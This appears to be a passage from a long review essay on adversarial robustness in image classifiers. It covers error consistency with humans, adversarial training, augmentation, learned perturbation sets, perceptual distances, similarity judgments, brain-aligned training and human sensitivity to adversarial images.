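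The two results are compatible, because one concerns which pictures a model gets wrong and the other which features of a picture its answer depends on. A model and a person can misidentify the same blurred photograph for different reasons. The comparisons also differ in what they vary, and accuracy on one benchmark can rise through changes to the architecture or the training recipe, without broader data. Fel and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against treating accuracy as a sign of human-like vision than it is about the effect of broad data.

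### Errors at matched levels of difficulty

Comparisons of errors can mislead when some distortions are harder than others. To account for this, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human responses from Geirhos and colleagues, using 14 kinds of distortion and pictures from 16 categories. They measured the difficulty of each condition by how far human accuracy fell below its level on undistorted pictures, relative to the normal spread of that accuracy. They then used a statistical model to sort the conditions into four groups. They set aside the hardest group, in which people were only guessing, and concentrated on the moderate and severe groups.

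One of their measures, error consistency, asks whether two observers fail on the same pictures more often than chance would predict. If $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are their accuracies, then

$$\text{EC}=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}},\qquad p_{\text{exp}}=p_A\,p_B+(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

Suppose two observers each get 80 of 100 pictures right. By chance they would share about 4 of their 20 errors, for an expected agreement of 0.68. If they share 12, the observed agreement is 0.84 and the error consistency is 0.5. A second measure is based on whether they gave the same wrong answer to the pictures that both got wrong.

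Xu and colleagues tested 31 models of three types: convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. Vision-language models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learn from pictures together with text. The table orders the three types by the average of the two measures, relative to the agreement between people.

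| Difficulty for people | More human-like errors | Less human-like errors |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Vision-language models, convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Severe | Vision-language models, vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

Vision-language models were the only type in the better group both times. Vision transformers were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on undistorted pictures, but their errors under moderate distortion were the least human-like, so higher accuracy again did not mean closer agreement with people. Under severe blur and severe noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people was close to zero. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agree with each other.

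The comparison can't establish that text gives the vision-language models their lead, because these models also had far more training pictures than most of the others. Xu and colleagues leave open whether the differences between families come from architecture or training. Other gaps also remain despite broad training. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, report that vision models fail to capture all the levels of human concepts, from fine distinctions to coarse ones.

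People can easily see all of these distortions. A model could cope with blur exactly as people do and still be vulnerable to changes that nobody notices. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, found that imperceptible perturbations can greatly reduce CLIP's performance on new tasks. This is the most direct evidence here on whether broad training data is enough for adversarial robustness in the strict sense, and it suggests that it is not.

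### Data that people made

The limited success of vision-language models would be poor evidence that the world's structure leads learners to human concepts, because people wrote the text these models learn from. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that training a model to predict English captions rewards it for learning the abstractions of English, whether or not they are natural in Wentworth's sense. The results of Huh and colleagues fit this. CLIP aligned with language models more closely than other image models did, and the alignment fell after further training to classify ImageNet pictures. More detailed captions also increased the alignment between image and language models.

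Pictures without captions also reflect human choices, since somebody decided what to photograph, where to stand and which shots to keep. The essay *An Ontology of Representations* argues that current systems converge on the statistics of a human-scale world filtered through human instruments and theories. A cleaner test would be to train a model on recordings that nobody framed or described, and check whether it still divides the world as people do.

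"Data alone" can therefore mean either that the designer adds no preference by hand or that the model gets no information about people. Training on captions meets only the first condition. Like the finer labels discussed earlier, captions are data and not a prior, but they can carry a preference that came from people, as the filtered images of Ilyas and colleagues did. If captions did make a model robust, that would refute the strongest version of the argument, that no data could supply the preference. The preference might still have to come from people somehow.

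Captions only partly record people's preference for features such as a dog's ears over faint patterns. They list what people noticed and thought worth mentioning, with almost no information about what people failed to notice. A faint pattern that predicts the label "dog" also predicts the word "dog" in a caption, so captions, like labels, give the model no reason to prefer the ears. It would help to train on pairs of pictures that look identical to people and have the same caption, but where an attacker has altered one of the pictures. Web pages contain few such pairs, but adversarial training creates them.

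Some text, including many papers on adversarial examples, directly describes the limits of human sight. A model could learn from this text to describe accurately which changes people overlook, but still respond to those changes when it processes images.

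## Ways to give a model human invariances

Labels and captions record what people notice, so a model needs another source of information to learn to ignore what people overlook. Researchers have supplied this information in many forms, from a single number chosen by the designer to recordings from monkeys' brains. The methods differ in who decides which changes should not matter and in how much information about that decision they give the model.

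### Adversarial training as a choice of features

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) treats adversarial training as a way for the designer to choose what kind of features a network learns, whereas most research treats it as a defence against attackers. If the perturbation set contains changes that people ignore, such as those that are small in $L_2$ distance, the network comes to share more invariances with people, which should also push it towards features like theirs.

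They tested this on the network's representation $R(x)$, which here means the list of numbers in the layer just before the answer. Starting from a source picture $x_1$, they searched for a change that would give it the representation of a quite different target picture $x_2$:

$$\min_\delta \;\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

When a source picture of a dog is altered until its representation nearly matches that of a target picture of a bird, the result typically still looks like the dog if the model is a standard ResNet-50, but looks like the bird if the ResNet-50 was adversarially trained. With the adversarially trained model, the result also resembled the target when the search began from random noise, and when the target came from a class absent from the training set.

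The effect of adversarial training reaches well beyond the changes that the designer listed. Engstrom and colleagues capped the size of $\delta$ and found that the robust network's representation stayed far from the target until the cap was much larger than the perturbations used in training. This addresses the possible objection that the search has to make large, visible changes just because adversarial training makes representations hard to move by small steps.

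They also searched for pictures that maximise one number in the representation. With the standard network, the search mostly produced patterns that mean nothing to a person, but with the robust network it produced recognisable ones, and the same number led to the same concept from different starting pictures. That concept also appeared in the test photographs where the number was highest. Stopping the search early adds a single feature, such as stripes, to an otherwise intact photograph.

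Much of this evidence consists of example pictures. They are good evidence that people can recognise the robust network's features, but that doesn't mean the network sees as people do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks were no closer to monkey visual cortex than standard ones.

In adversarial training, the designer supplies very little information, only a way to measure changes to an image and a maximum size for those changes. The main drawbacks are longer computing time and lower accuracy on unaltered images. For example, an attack with seven gradient steps makes each training step require about eight times as much computation.

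### Invariances built in or taught by example

Designers were choosing invariances long before anyone worried about adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of convolutional layers, which date from Kunihiko Fukushima's work in 1980 and reflect the fact that moving an object across a picture does not change what it is. A convolution applies the same weights $w$ at every position:

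$$(w * x)_i=\sum_j w_j\,x_{i+j}$$

A filter that subtracts from each pixel the one to its right turns the row (0, 0, 5, 1, 0, 0) into (0, −5, 4, 1, 0). If the pattern moves one pixel to the right, the outputs also move one place, giving (0, 0, −5, 4, 1). The filter is equivariant, meaning that its output shifts along with its input. If the next layer keeps only the largest output, it gets 4 both times, so the result is invariant to the shift.

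Sharing weights also gives the network fewer weights to learn from data. Connecting every point of one 32 by 32 grid to every point of another takes over a million separate weights, whereas a 3 by 3 filter has nine. *Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) lists convolution and data augmentation among the methods that use known symmetries to learn from less data.

However, this invariance covers only shifts, and even those imperfectly in practice. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues reported in 2017 that simple rotations and translations can cause convolutional networks to misclassify images. This invariance also gives no protection against small changes to pixel values. The ResNet-50 that lost nearly all its accuracy under attack in the tests by Crawford and colleagues is a convolutional network.

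Data augmentation teaches an invariance by example. The designer lists alterations, such as flips, crops or added blur, and trains the network on altered pictures with their original labels. If $T$ is the distribution from which training draws the alterations $t$, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta,t(x),y)\big]$$

Adversarial training would train the network on the worst alteration in the list instead of averaging over all of them, as augmentation does. If one alteration in a hundred fools the network, the average error rate is 1%, but an attacker would choose that alteration every time.

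Both methods depend on a person's judgment about the task, and that judgment can be wrong. A left-right flip leaves a photograph of a dog correctly labelled but turns the letter "b" into a "d". The images and their labels do not show which flips are safe, so both methods are consistent with the argument that the preference has to come from outside the data.

### Perturbation sets learned from pairs

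Nobody can easily write a formula for every way that fog or evening light changes a photograph, but it is possible to collect examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs $(x,\tilde x)$, in which $\tilde x$ is an altered version of $x$. From these they train a generator $g$ that takes a picture and a short code $z$ and produces an altered picture. The perturbation set is whatever the generator can produce from codes up to a certain size:

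$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{\,g(z,x):\|z\|\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which has three components. An encoder looks at both pictures and proposes codes for the change between them. A second network sees only the original and predicts which codes are likely. The generator then rebuilds the altered picture from the original and a code. Training maximises

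$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid\tilde x,x)}\big[\log p(\tilde x\mid z,x)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tilde x,x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second uses KL, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to penalise the encoder for codes that are unlikely given the original picture alone. Wong and Kolter prove that if the model is trained well enough on this objective, the set contains a close copy of each real altered picture and gives such pictures a high probability. They add that real autoencoders may not reach the ideal limits in the proof.

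Adversarial training then works as usual, except that the attacker searches over codes instead of pixel values. The CIFAR-10 set was learned from 12 kinds of corruption, including blur and weather effects, and three others were kept out of training. The table shows accuracy on the test images. The last column is accuracy when an attacker picks the most damaging code no larger than the median size.

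| Training | Unaltered | 12 corruptions | 3 new corruptions | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% |
| Augmentation with the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% |
| AugMix, a general augmentation method | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% | 34.4% |
| Adversarial, max norm | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% |
| Augmentation from the learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% |
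| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% |

The last column favours the final two methods, since the same generator defines both their training and the test. On the new corruptions, which are a fairer comparison, the learned set beats direct augmentation by almost five points. Nearly all of that gain comes from training on the generator's random samples, and searching for the worst code adds only 0.3 points. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly falls, which is unusual for a robust network. Wong and Kolter warn that the other methods had different aims and used different data.

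A second experiment used about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The networks had to label the materials in each picture. Under the strongest lighting attack, the adversarially trained network scored 35.4%, compared with 27.1% for a network trained directly on the photographs. But the directly trained network did better under ordinary changes of lighting, scoring 45.2% compared with 41.7%.

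In these pairs, the variation comes mostly from real lamps and windows rather than a designer's formula. People contribute less than they do to a hand-written set, but someone still decided that two photographs of a scene under different light should get the same answer. Someone who wanted a model to tell the time of day from the light, for example, would pair the photographs differently.

### A distance that approximates perception

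A network trained against one type of attack often fails against others that people find just as hard to see. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, therefore try to cover all imperceptible changes at once. Since no one has a formula for human perception, they use a stand-in called LPIPS, which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It runs two pictures through an image network, rescales the activations in every layer, strings them together as $\phi(x)$, and measures

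$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

The original LPIPS weights the activations to fit human judgments. Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out, so their distance uses no perceptual data directly.

To test whether the distance matches human perception, online workers saw a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then an altered version for another second. They said whether the two pictures were the same or different. About 14,000 answers covered seven types of attack at three strengths. Distances computed with AlexNet, an early image network trained to classify ImageNet, had a correlation of $r=0.94$ with how often people saw a difference. Even a network with random weights did better than $L_2$ distance. These correlations compare averages over groups of pictures, so the distance could still be badly wrong for a particular picture.

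Their training method replaces the usual ball with all images within a chosen LPIPS distance of the original. One version measures this distance with AlexNet, and the other uses the activations of the network being trained, so the distance changes as the network learns. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results against four attacks that neither perceptual version trained on. The spatial attack bends the image slightly, and the last column shows how many images a network classifies correctly under all four attacks.

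| Training | Unaltered | Max norm | $L_2$ | Spatial | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, max norm | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| Adversarial, worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual, own activations | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
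| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

The perceptual versions do at least as well against all four attacks together as a network trained on all four, and they took about a quarter of the time to train. On 100 ImageNet classes, the better version classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five attacks (the original four plus a new one), compared with 12.3% for the best rival. However, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.1% to 72.6%.

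The robustness is still limited, since an attack that searches within the LPIPS distance itself reduced the best CIFAR-10 network to 9.8% accuracy. Training may also leave out some invisible changes because LPIPS would count them as large. The distance is computed with AlexNet, a standard network, and Engstrom and colleagues found that an invisible change can move a standard network's representation a long way.

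### Human judgments of similarity

Researchers can also ask people what they find alike and train on the answers. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, by Muttenthaler and colleagues, uses odd-one-out questions, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one that fits least well with the others. Such answers are expensive to collect, so the study stretches a small set of them in three steps:

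1. It takes a large network trained on pictures and text, and fits a linear transformation of its representation to people's answers about 1,854 objects. The result is a "teacher" that also imitates how unsure people are.
2. It uses the teacher to sort ImageNet pictures into clusters, draws two pictures from one cluster and a third from another, and records the teacher's probabilities for each possible odd one out. This can produce as many simulated answers as training needs.
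3. It fine-tunes other networks to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original parameters.

The probabilities come from the similarity within each of the three pairs. If the similarities are 2, 1 and 0, taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training on these probabilities, rather than on the choice alone, conveys which pictures people would be fairly confident about and which would leave them almost evenly split.

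The teacher matched human answers on 61.7% of test questions. Guessing would score 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7%. To test the fine-tuned networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new answers from 473 people. The largest gains came on broad comparisons, such as those between animals and plants. Standard networks agreed with the majority answer on 36.1% to 57.4% of these questions, and the fine-tuned ones on 65.7% to 68.6%. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others on 61.9%, so the fine-tuned networks matched the majority answer more often than a typical participant did.

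The comparisons with other models also bear on whether broad data are enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model trained on text and images, did about as well as the better standard vision networks and much worse than the fine-tuned ones. Networks trained on Ecoset, a picture collection designed to reflect what people encounter in life, matched human answers very poorly.

Fine-tuning also helped on other tasks. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests in which networks had to learn a class from a single example. It rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify and people classify more accurately.

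Those photographs contain no adversarial perturbations, and there is little reason to expect the method to help against them. The participants compared different objects rather than a picture and a slightly altered copy, so their answers contain almost no information about invisible changes. The training penalties are also meant to preserve the fine-grained structure of the original representation. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgments are flawed and may differ between cultures, so perfect agreement with them is not always desirable.

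### Recordings from visual cortex

Brain activity might carry information that people cannot report. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) recorded from monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects, and trained a network's late layers to respond more like it. According to the summary in Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), *Monkey upload*, the network became more similar to IT cortex even for monkeys and pictures left out of training. It also became more robust to adversarial attacks and agreed better with human behaviour.

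Such gains should be tested against a control, because any extra training target can smooth a network's responses. Earlier studies that used recordings from monkeys' V1, the first visual area of the cortex, found comparable improvements when they replaced the recordings with noise that had similar statistics, so the improvements didn't depend on anything specific to the monkeys' vision.

In a stricter test, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared networks aligned with activity from seven areas of the human visual system (*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks*). Networks guided by later areas withstood attacks better than those guided by V1, and better than controls trained on random signals or on real brain responses paired with the wrong pictures. Mismatched responses have the same overall statistics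 as matched ones, so the benefit must come from how the brain responds to each particular picture.

Shao and colleagues then tested one possible explanation of what the networks had learned, which was that they relied on coarser detail. Across the networks, robustness correlated at 0.98 with reliance on a band of medium detail that people need for recognising objects. But when the team trained new networks to depend on that band, robustness fell. Training networks to depend on the coarsest detail improved robustness only modestly. The shift in detail seems to be a by-product of something else in the recordings that nobody has yet identified.

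Jain and colleagues had less encouraging results. They aligned three stages of a small network with monkey recordings from V1, an intermediate area called V4, and IT, then tested it on 19 kinds of image corruption. The results depended on the formula used to compare the network with the brain. With all three areas aligned, one formula gave reliable gains on four corruptions, a second on two, and the standard one on none. Randomising the recordings slightly affected the first formula's results but made no difference to the second's, so the monkeys' responses probably do not explain the second formula's gains. Alignment also increased the time for each pass through the data from 14 seconds to 77, and the network was only about 45% accurate on ordinary images.

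There may also be a limit to how much robustness a model can gain from neural data. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) suggests that adversarially trained networks may already match the robustness of neurons in monkey cortex. If so, copying the responses of one brain area would add little to adversarial training, and people's resistance to small perturbations would have to depend on how the brain processes those responses afterwards.

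### Where the human choice goes

| Method | Information it carries | Human choice behind it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training in a ball | A distance measure and a maximum size | Which changes are too small to matter | Slow training, lower accuracy on unaltered images |
| Convolution | An object keeps its identity when it moves | Which symmetry to build in | Needs a symmetry that someone can write down |
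| Augmentation | Alterations that keep the label | Which alterations to list | Weak protection in the worst case |
| Learned perturbation set | Pairs of pictures with the same answer | Which pairs to collect | Paired data and an extra network |
| Perceptual distance | How far a network's activations move | Which network, and how large a change to allow | A loss of 12 to 23 points on unaltered CIFAR-10 images |
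| Similarity judgments | Which objects people find alike | Which objects and people to include | Human answers, with little about invisible changes |
| Brain recordings | Responses to particular pictures | Which species, brain area and pictures | Scarce data, slow training, uneven gains |

None of these methods gets robustness from ordinary labels and the accuracy objective alone, which supports the argument that the preference has to come from elsewhere. But paired photographs, similarity judgments and brain recordings are all data, and each has improved some form of robustness. These results count against the strongest version of the argument, that no data could supply the preference.

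With brain recordings, researchers choose only whose vision to copy. The preference can come from an animal, and nobody has to be able to state it. The monkey's visual system acquired it through evolution and experience, much as Quine supposed people acquired their sense of similarity.

Perceptual training with the network's own activations comes closest to refuting a narrower claim, that labelled examples of one task cannot identify the right invariances. On CIFAR-10 it used only the ordinary pictures and their ten labels, yet the network gained some robustness to four attacks that were not used in training. People added the instruction to keep the answer stable, the formula for the distance and the maximum size of a change. They had a reason to choose that formula, because researchers already knew that distances of this type agree with human judgments. But the agreement did not come from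 fitting the network to those judgments, and some of it was there before training, when the network had only its architecture and random weights.

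## How far robust models match human perception

Each of these methods makes a model rely on some features more than others, but people may rely on different ones. A robust model can still respond to details that people overlook, or it can learn to ignore differences that people see. To find out, researchers need to show the same images to people and models, including images designed to mislead.

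### What small perturbations do to people

People are not completely immune to the perturbations that fool networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people under conditions that make mistakes likely. Each photograph appeared for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The perturbations came from an attack on ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurred the picture much as the eye does. They changed pixel values by up to 32/255, which is noticeable on a screen but does not hide the subject from anyone with time to look.

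As a control, some photographs carried the same perturbation upside down. This kept the perturbation's strength and texture, but changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. Most participants were less accurate when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. In another condition, neither of the two answers was right. For example, participants had to call an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" either a cat or a dog. People picked the attack's target more than half the time in all three groups, which they would not have done if the perturbation had only made the picture worse.

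Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. This figure comes from their first experiment, which has the same numbers of participants as that of Elsayed and colleagues and appears to reanalyse the same data. When about 50 other people sorted cats from dogs with no time limit, they still made errors on 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls, so some perturbations may have covered up useful parts of the image.

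Three further experiments avoided this problem with smaller perturbations and unlimited viewing time. Participants compared two altered copies of one photograph and chose the copy that looked more like a given class. In the most informative version, one copy of a photograph of an omelette, for example, was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. The omelette itself could not guide their choice, since it appeared in both copies.

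About 390 people took part in each experiment. They chose the copy that the networks favoured roughly 53% to 57% of the time across perturbation sizes from 2/255 to 16/255, except in the omelette version, where the figure was 52% with the smallest perturbations. A network not used to make the perturbations chose the favoured copy 85.3% of the time.

So people seem to share some of the networks' sensitivity to these patterns but give it very little weight. If so, non-robust features are less foreign to human perception than the phrase "features that people cannot see" suggests. A model that didn't react to such perturbations would then be slightly less sensitive than people, although this would hardly ever change a label.

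The kind of network used in the attack also matters. When people were shown two perturbations towards the same class, they preferred the one from a self-attention network (the type that includes vision transformers) to the one from a convolutional network in about 60% of pairs or slightly more. The self-attention perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely. Images optimised to control an adversarially trained network can also influence human behaviour. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found this, including one by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023).

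### Guessing the label a machine gave

Some adversarial images contain visible patterns, and people can often work out how a network labelled them. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments with 1,800 people online. The first used 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". When people chose between the network's label and a random one from the set, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel", a majority still picked its first choice on 71% of the images.

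When people chose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% by chance. People matched the network about as well when the instructions asked what the picture was, without mentioning a machine. Most participants also beat chance on handwritten digits with some altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and solid objects with misleading textures. Beating chance requires little agreement, though, and for these sets Zhou and Firestone mainly report how many people and images were above chance.

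Dujmović and colleagues dispute the finding in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They describe the agreement between people and machines as weak and highly variable, and attribute the rest to educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and the small number of labels to choose from. When they controlled for the choice of images, labels, attack and training data, agreement fell to near chance. Both papers report that people can sometimes guess a machine's label, but they differ on whether this is because people and machines see images in a similar way.

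We can't infer much from either result about perturbations spread thinly over a whole photograph. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher those, but suggest that the reason may be the limits of the eye rather than how people categorise objects. Some of these perturbations are too small to change any value that a monitor displays. If Zhou and Firestone are right, part of human robustness comes from the eye's limited sensitivity, and a model could copy that part without learning anything about which features people care about.

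Zhou and Firestone also point out that a person can think a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one, whereas a classifier has to pick the best label on its list. Their forced-choice task doesn't let people express this distinction either. The network appears to mistake a golden blob for a bagel, but a person who picks "bagel" in the task is not making that mistake.

### Why pixel distance is a poor stand-in

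Adversarial training usually expresses its preference as a distance between pixel values. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, argued that the relevant distance is the one people use. They split human labelling, $f_2$, into a step $g_2$ that extracts the features people need for the task, and a simple decision based on those features. For a model $f_1$ and an input $x$, an adversarial example is then any $x'$ with

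$$f_1(x')\ne f_1(x),\qquad d_2\big(g_2(x),g_2(x')\big)<\delta_2,\qquad f_2(x')=f_2(x)$$

where $d_2$ measures distance between the features that people extract. A change to the background of a handwritten digit could have almost no length under this definition, however many pixels it affects, because people do not need those pixels to read the digit.

Nobody can write down $g_2$. Wang and colleagues anticipate the objection that if human labelling were easy to model, there would be little need for machine learning. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues prove a version of this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They call a distance aligned with human labels if, for any input $x$, every input that people label the same way as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any input they label differently. With such a distance, a nearest-neighbour rule would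 match human labels perfectly, so constructing the distance is as hard as solving the task.

Their definition is stricter than a designer needs. A perturbation set only has to be accurate near a given picture, and does not have to place every dog closer to every other dog than to any cat. But pixel distance fails even near a single picture, as one of their examples from MNIST shows. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1.

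Changing 20 pixels turns a particular 3 into a 5. Tramèr and colleagues measured this change by the number of pixels, but straight-line distance has the same problem. No radius guarantees the right label for both this 5 and a greyer version of the 3. The change from 3 to 5 has a length of at most $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.47. Shifting the brightness of all 784 pixels by 0.16 has a length of $0.16\times\sqrt{784}$, or 4.48, and leaves a 3 that is still easy to read. A model that keeps its answer under every change of length up to 4.5 will label the 5 as a 3, but a model trained only on shorter changes may fail on the greyer 3.

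Photographs can show the same mismatch. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet picture changes the image by an $L_2$ distance of 19, yet random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

### Ignoring changes that alter the label

Labelling the new 5 as a 3 is an example of excessive invariance, in which a model keeps its answer although the true label has changed. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack to find such cases. For each digit, the attack finds the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, then changes the original to look more like that image, within a fixed limit. They made 100 such images for each limit and added others by hand with an image editor.

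Forty people labelled these images, which were mixed in with ordinary digits. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of those who saw the image gave it the same new label. The table compares the success rates with how often models matched the human label on images whose most common human label had changed. The five robust models include adversarially trained ones and others with different defences.

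| Limit on the change | Attack changed the human label | Standard network matched people | Robust models matched people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels, about 26 on average | 55% | 80% | 27% to 58% |
| 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 33% | 0% to 19% |
| 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 51% | 8% to 27% |

The standard network did better than every robust model in all three rows. Some of the robust models were not designed for changes of the size or type tested, so their errors do not always contradict their designers' claims. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with increasingly large perturbations, agreement with people fell as robustness rose. Even a network trained with a perturbation limit below 0.1 was more vulnerable to these images than a standard one.

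The most striking result comes from a model with a mathematical guarantee. Its designers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move the model's answer away from the correct label. On the 100 automatically made images within that limit, the model gave the original digit 96% of the time but matched the human labels only about 60% of the time. On the images made by hand, it matched people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but when an allowed change turns one digit into another, the guaranteed answer is wrong.

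A model can ignore the differences that define the classes and still score well on ordinary test images. A classification problem that Tramèr and colleagues devised shows how. Suppose the true class is $+1$ or $-1$. The first number in each input is 0.5 or −0.5 and always has the sign of the true class. The second is 1 or −1. Its sign matches the class in only 50.5% of all the inputs that people could label, but in 99% of those in the dataset, because the people who assembled it removed unusual cases.

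An adversary who can shift each number by 0.6 can reverse the sign of the first number but not of the second. Adversarial training with that limit therefore favours the second number, and the model is about 99% accurate on the dataset, with or without an attack. But if the first number drops from 0.5 to −0.1, the true class changes and the model's answer does not. The second number is an overly robust feature, meaning that it still predicts the label in the dataset after any allowed change but has almost nothing to do with what people mean by the classes. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels seems to be such a feature, since it predicts the digit 8 fairly well and withstands changes of 0.4.

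This resembles the problem with non-robust features. In both cases, a feature that people do not use predicts well on the available data, but here adversarial training increases the model's reliance on the feature instead of reducing it. More varied data would help, because the feature would stop predicting the class. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by adding rotations and shifts during adversarial training on MNIST. The networks then agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still agreed less often than the standard network.

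A limit of 0.4 is much larger than the 8/255, or about 0.03, that researchers often use for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that the problem also arises at intermediate sizes. Changes of 16/255 can make a picture of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people who label CIFAR-10 pictures, and changes of 32/255 can move a picture from one CIFAR-10 class towards another. Some defences for CIFAR-10 aim at robustness to 32/255. A network that met this target perfectly would have to get some pictures wrong by human standards, and those errors would count as successes in its robustness score.

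### Images that divide robust models

For images far from any training photograph, the adversarial loss does not directly constrain where the boundaries between classes fall. Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks draw those boundaries where people do. They used two convolutional networks and two transformer-based ones, all adversarially trained on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

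They built each test image to divide two of the networks, with a different target class for each, such as "lion" and "race car". If $f_\theta(A\mid x)$ is the probability that one network gives to its target $A$, and $f_\phi(B\mid x)$ is the probability that the other gives to $B$, they searched for images that minimise

$$-\log f_\theta(A\mid x)-\log f_\phi(B\mid x)$$

This value is close to zero only when both networks are confident in conflicting answers. The search adjusted the inputs of an image generator instead of individual pixels. When both networks were robust, earlier work that adjusted pixels had often produced pictures in which people could recognise nothing. The generator kept the shapes object-like, although some remained ambiguous.

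The result was 1,008 images from six pairs of networks and eight classes. Sixty people chose between the two target classes, and ten of them judged each image. Each network matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images built against that network, while the majority vote of the other nine people matched that choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better when people said they were certain, or on images where all ten people agreed, which the networks matched 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

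The image selection method determines part of this result. The two networks compared on each image give opposite answers, so any label a person picks matches exactly one of them. The average over the four networks therefore has to be about 50%, however people respond, but the matches can be divided unevenly between the networks. If one network's boundaries had been in the same places as people's, it would have matched people on most of its images and the others would have scored well below 50%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating people whose choices followed one network's predictions, and that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

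With real people, no pair of networks split more unevenly than 57.9% to 42.1%, and none of the splits differed reliably from an even one. So none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others, and each was often confident in an answer that most people rejected. The 50% figure doesn't estimate how often these networks disagree with people in general, since on ordinary ImageNet photographs they choose the correct label out of 1,000 between 71.0% and 79.7% of the time.

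The comparison is fairer when a network played no part in making the images. Each of the four networks matched people between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time on images made using the other three. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks on all 1,008 images. On average, these networks agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time and with one another 67.2% of the time. Two people agreed 81.3% of the time on average, so a network from this group would stand out in a group of people.

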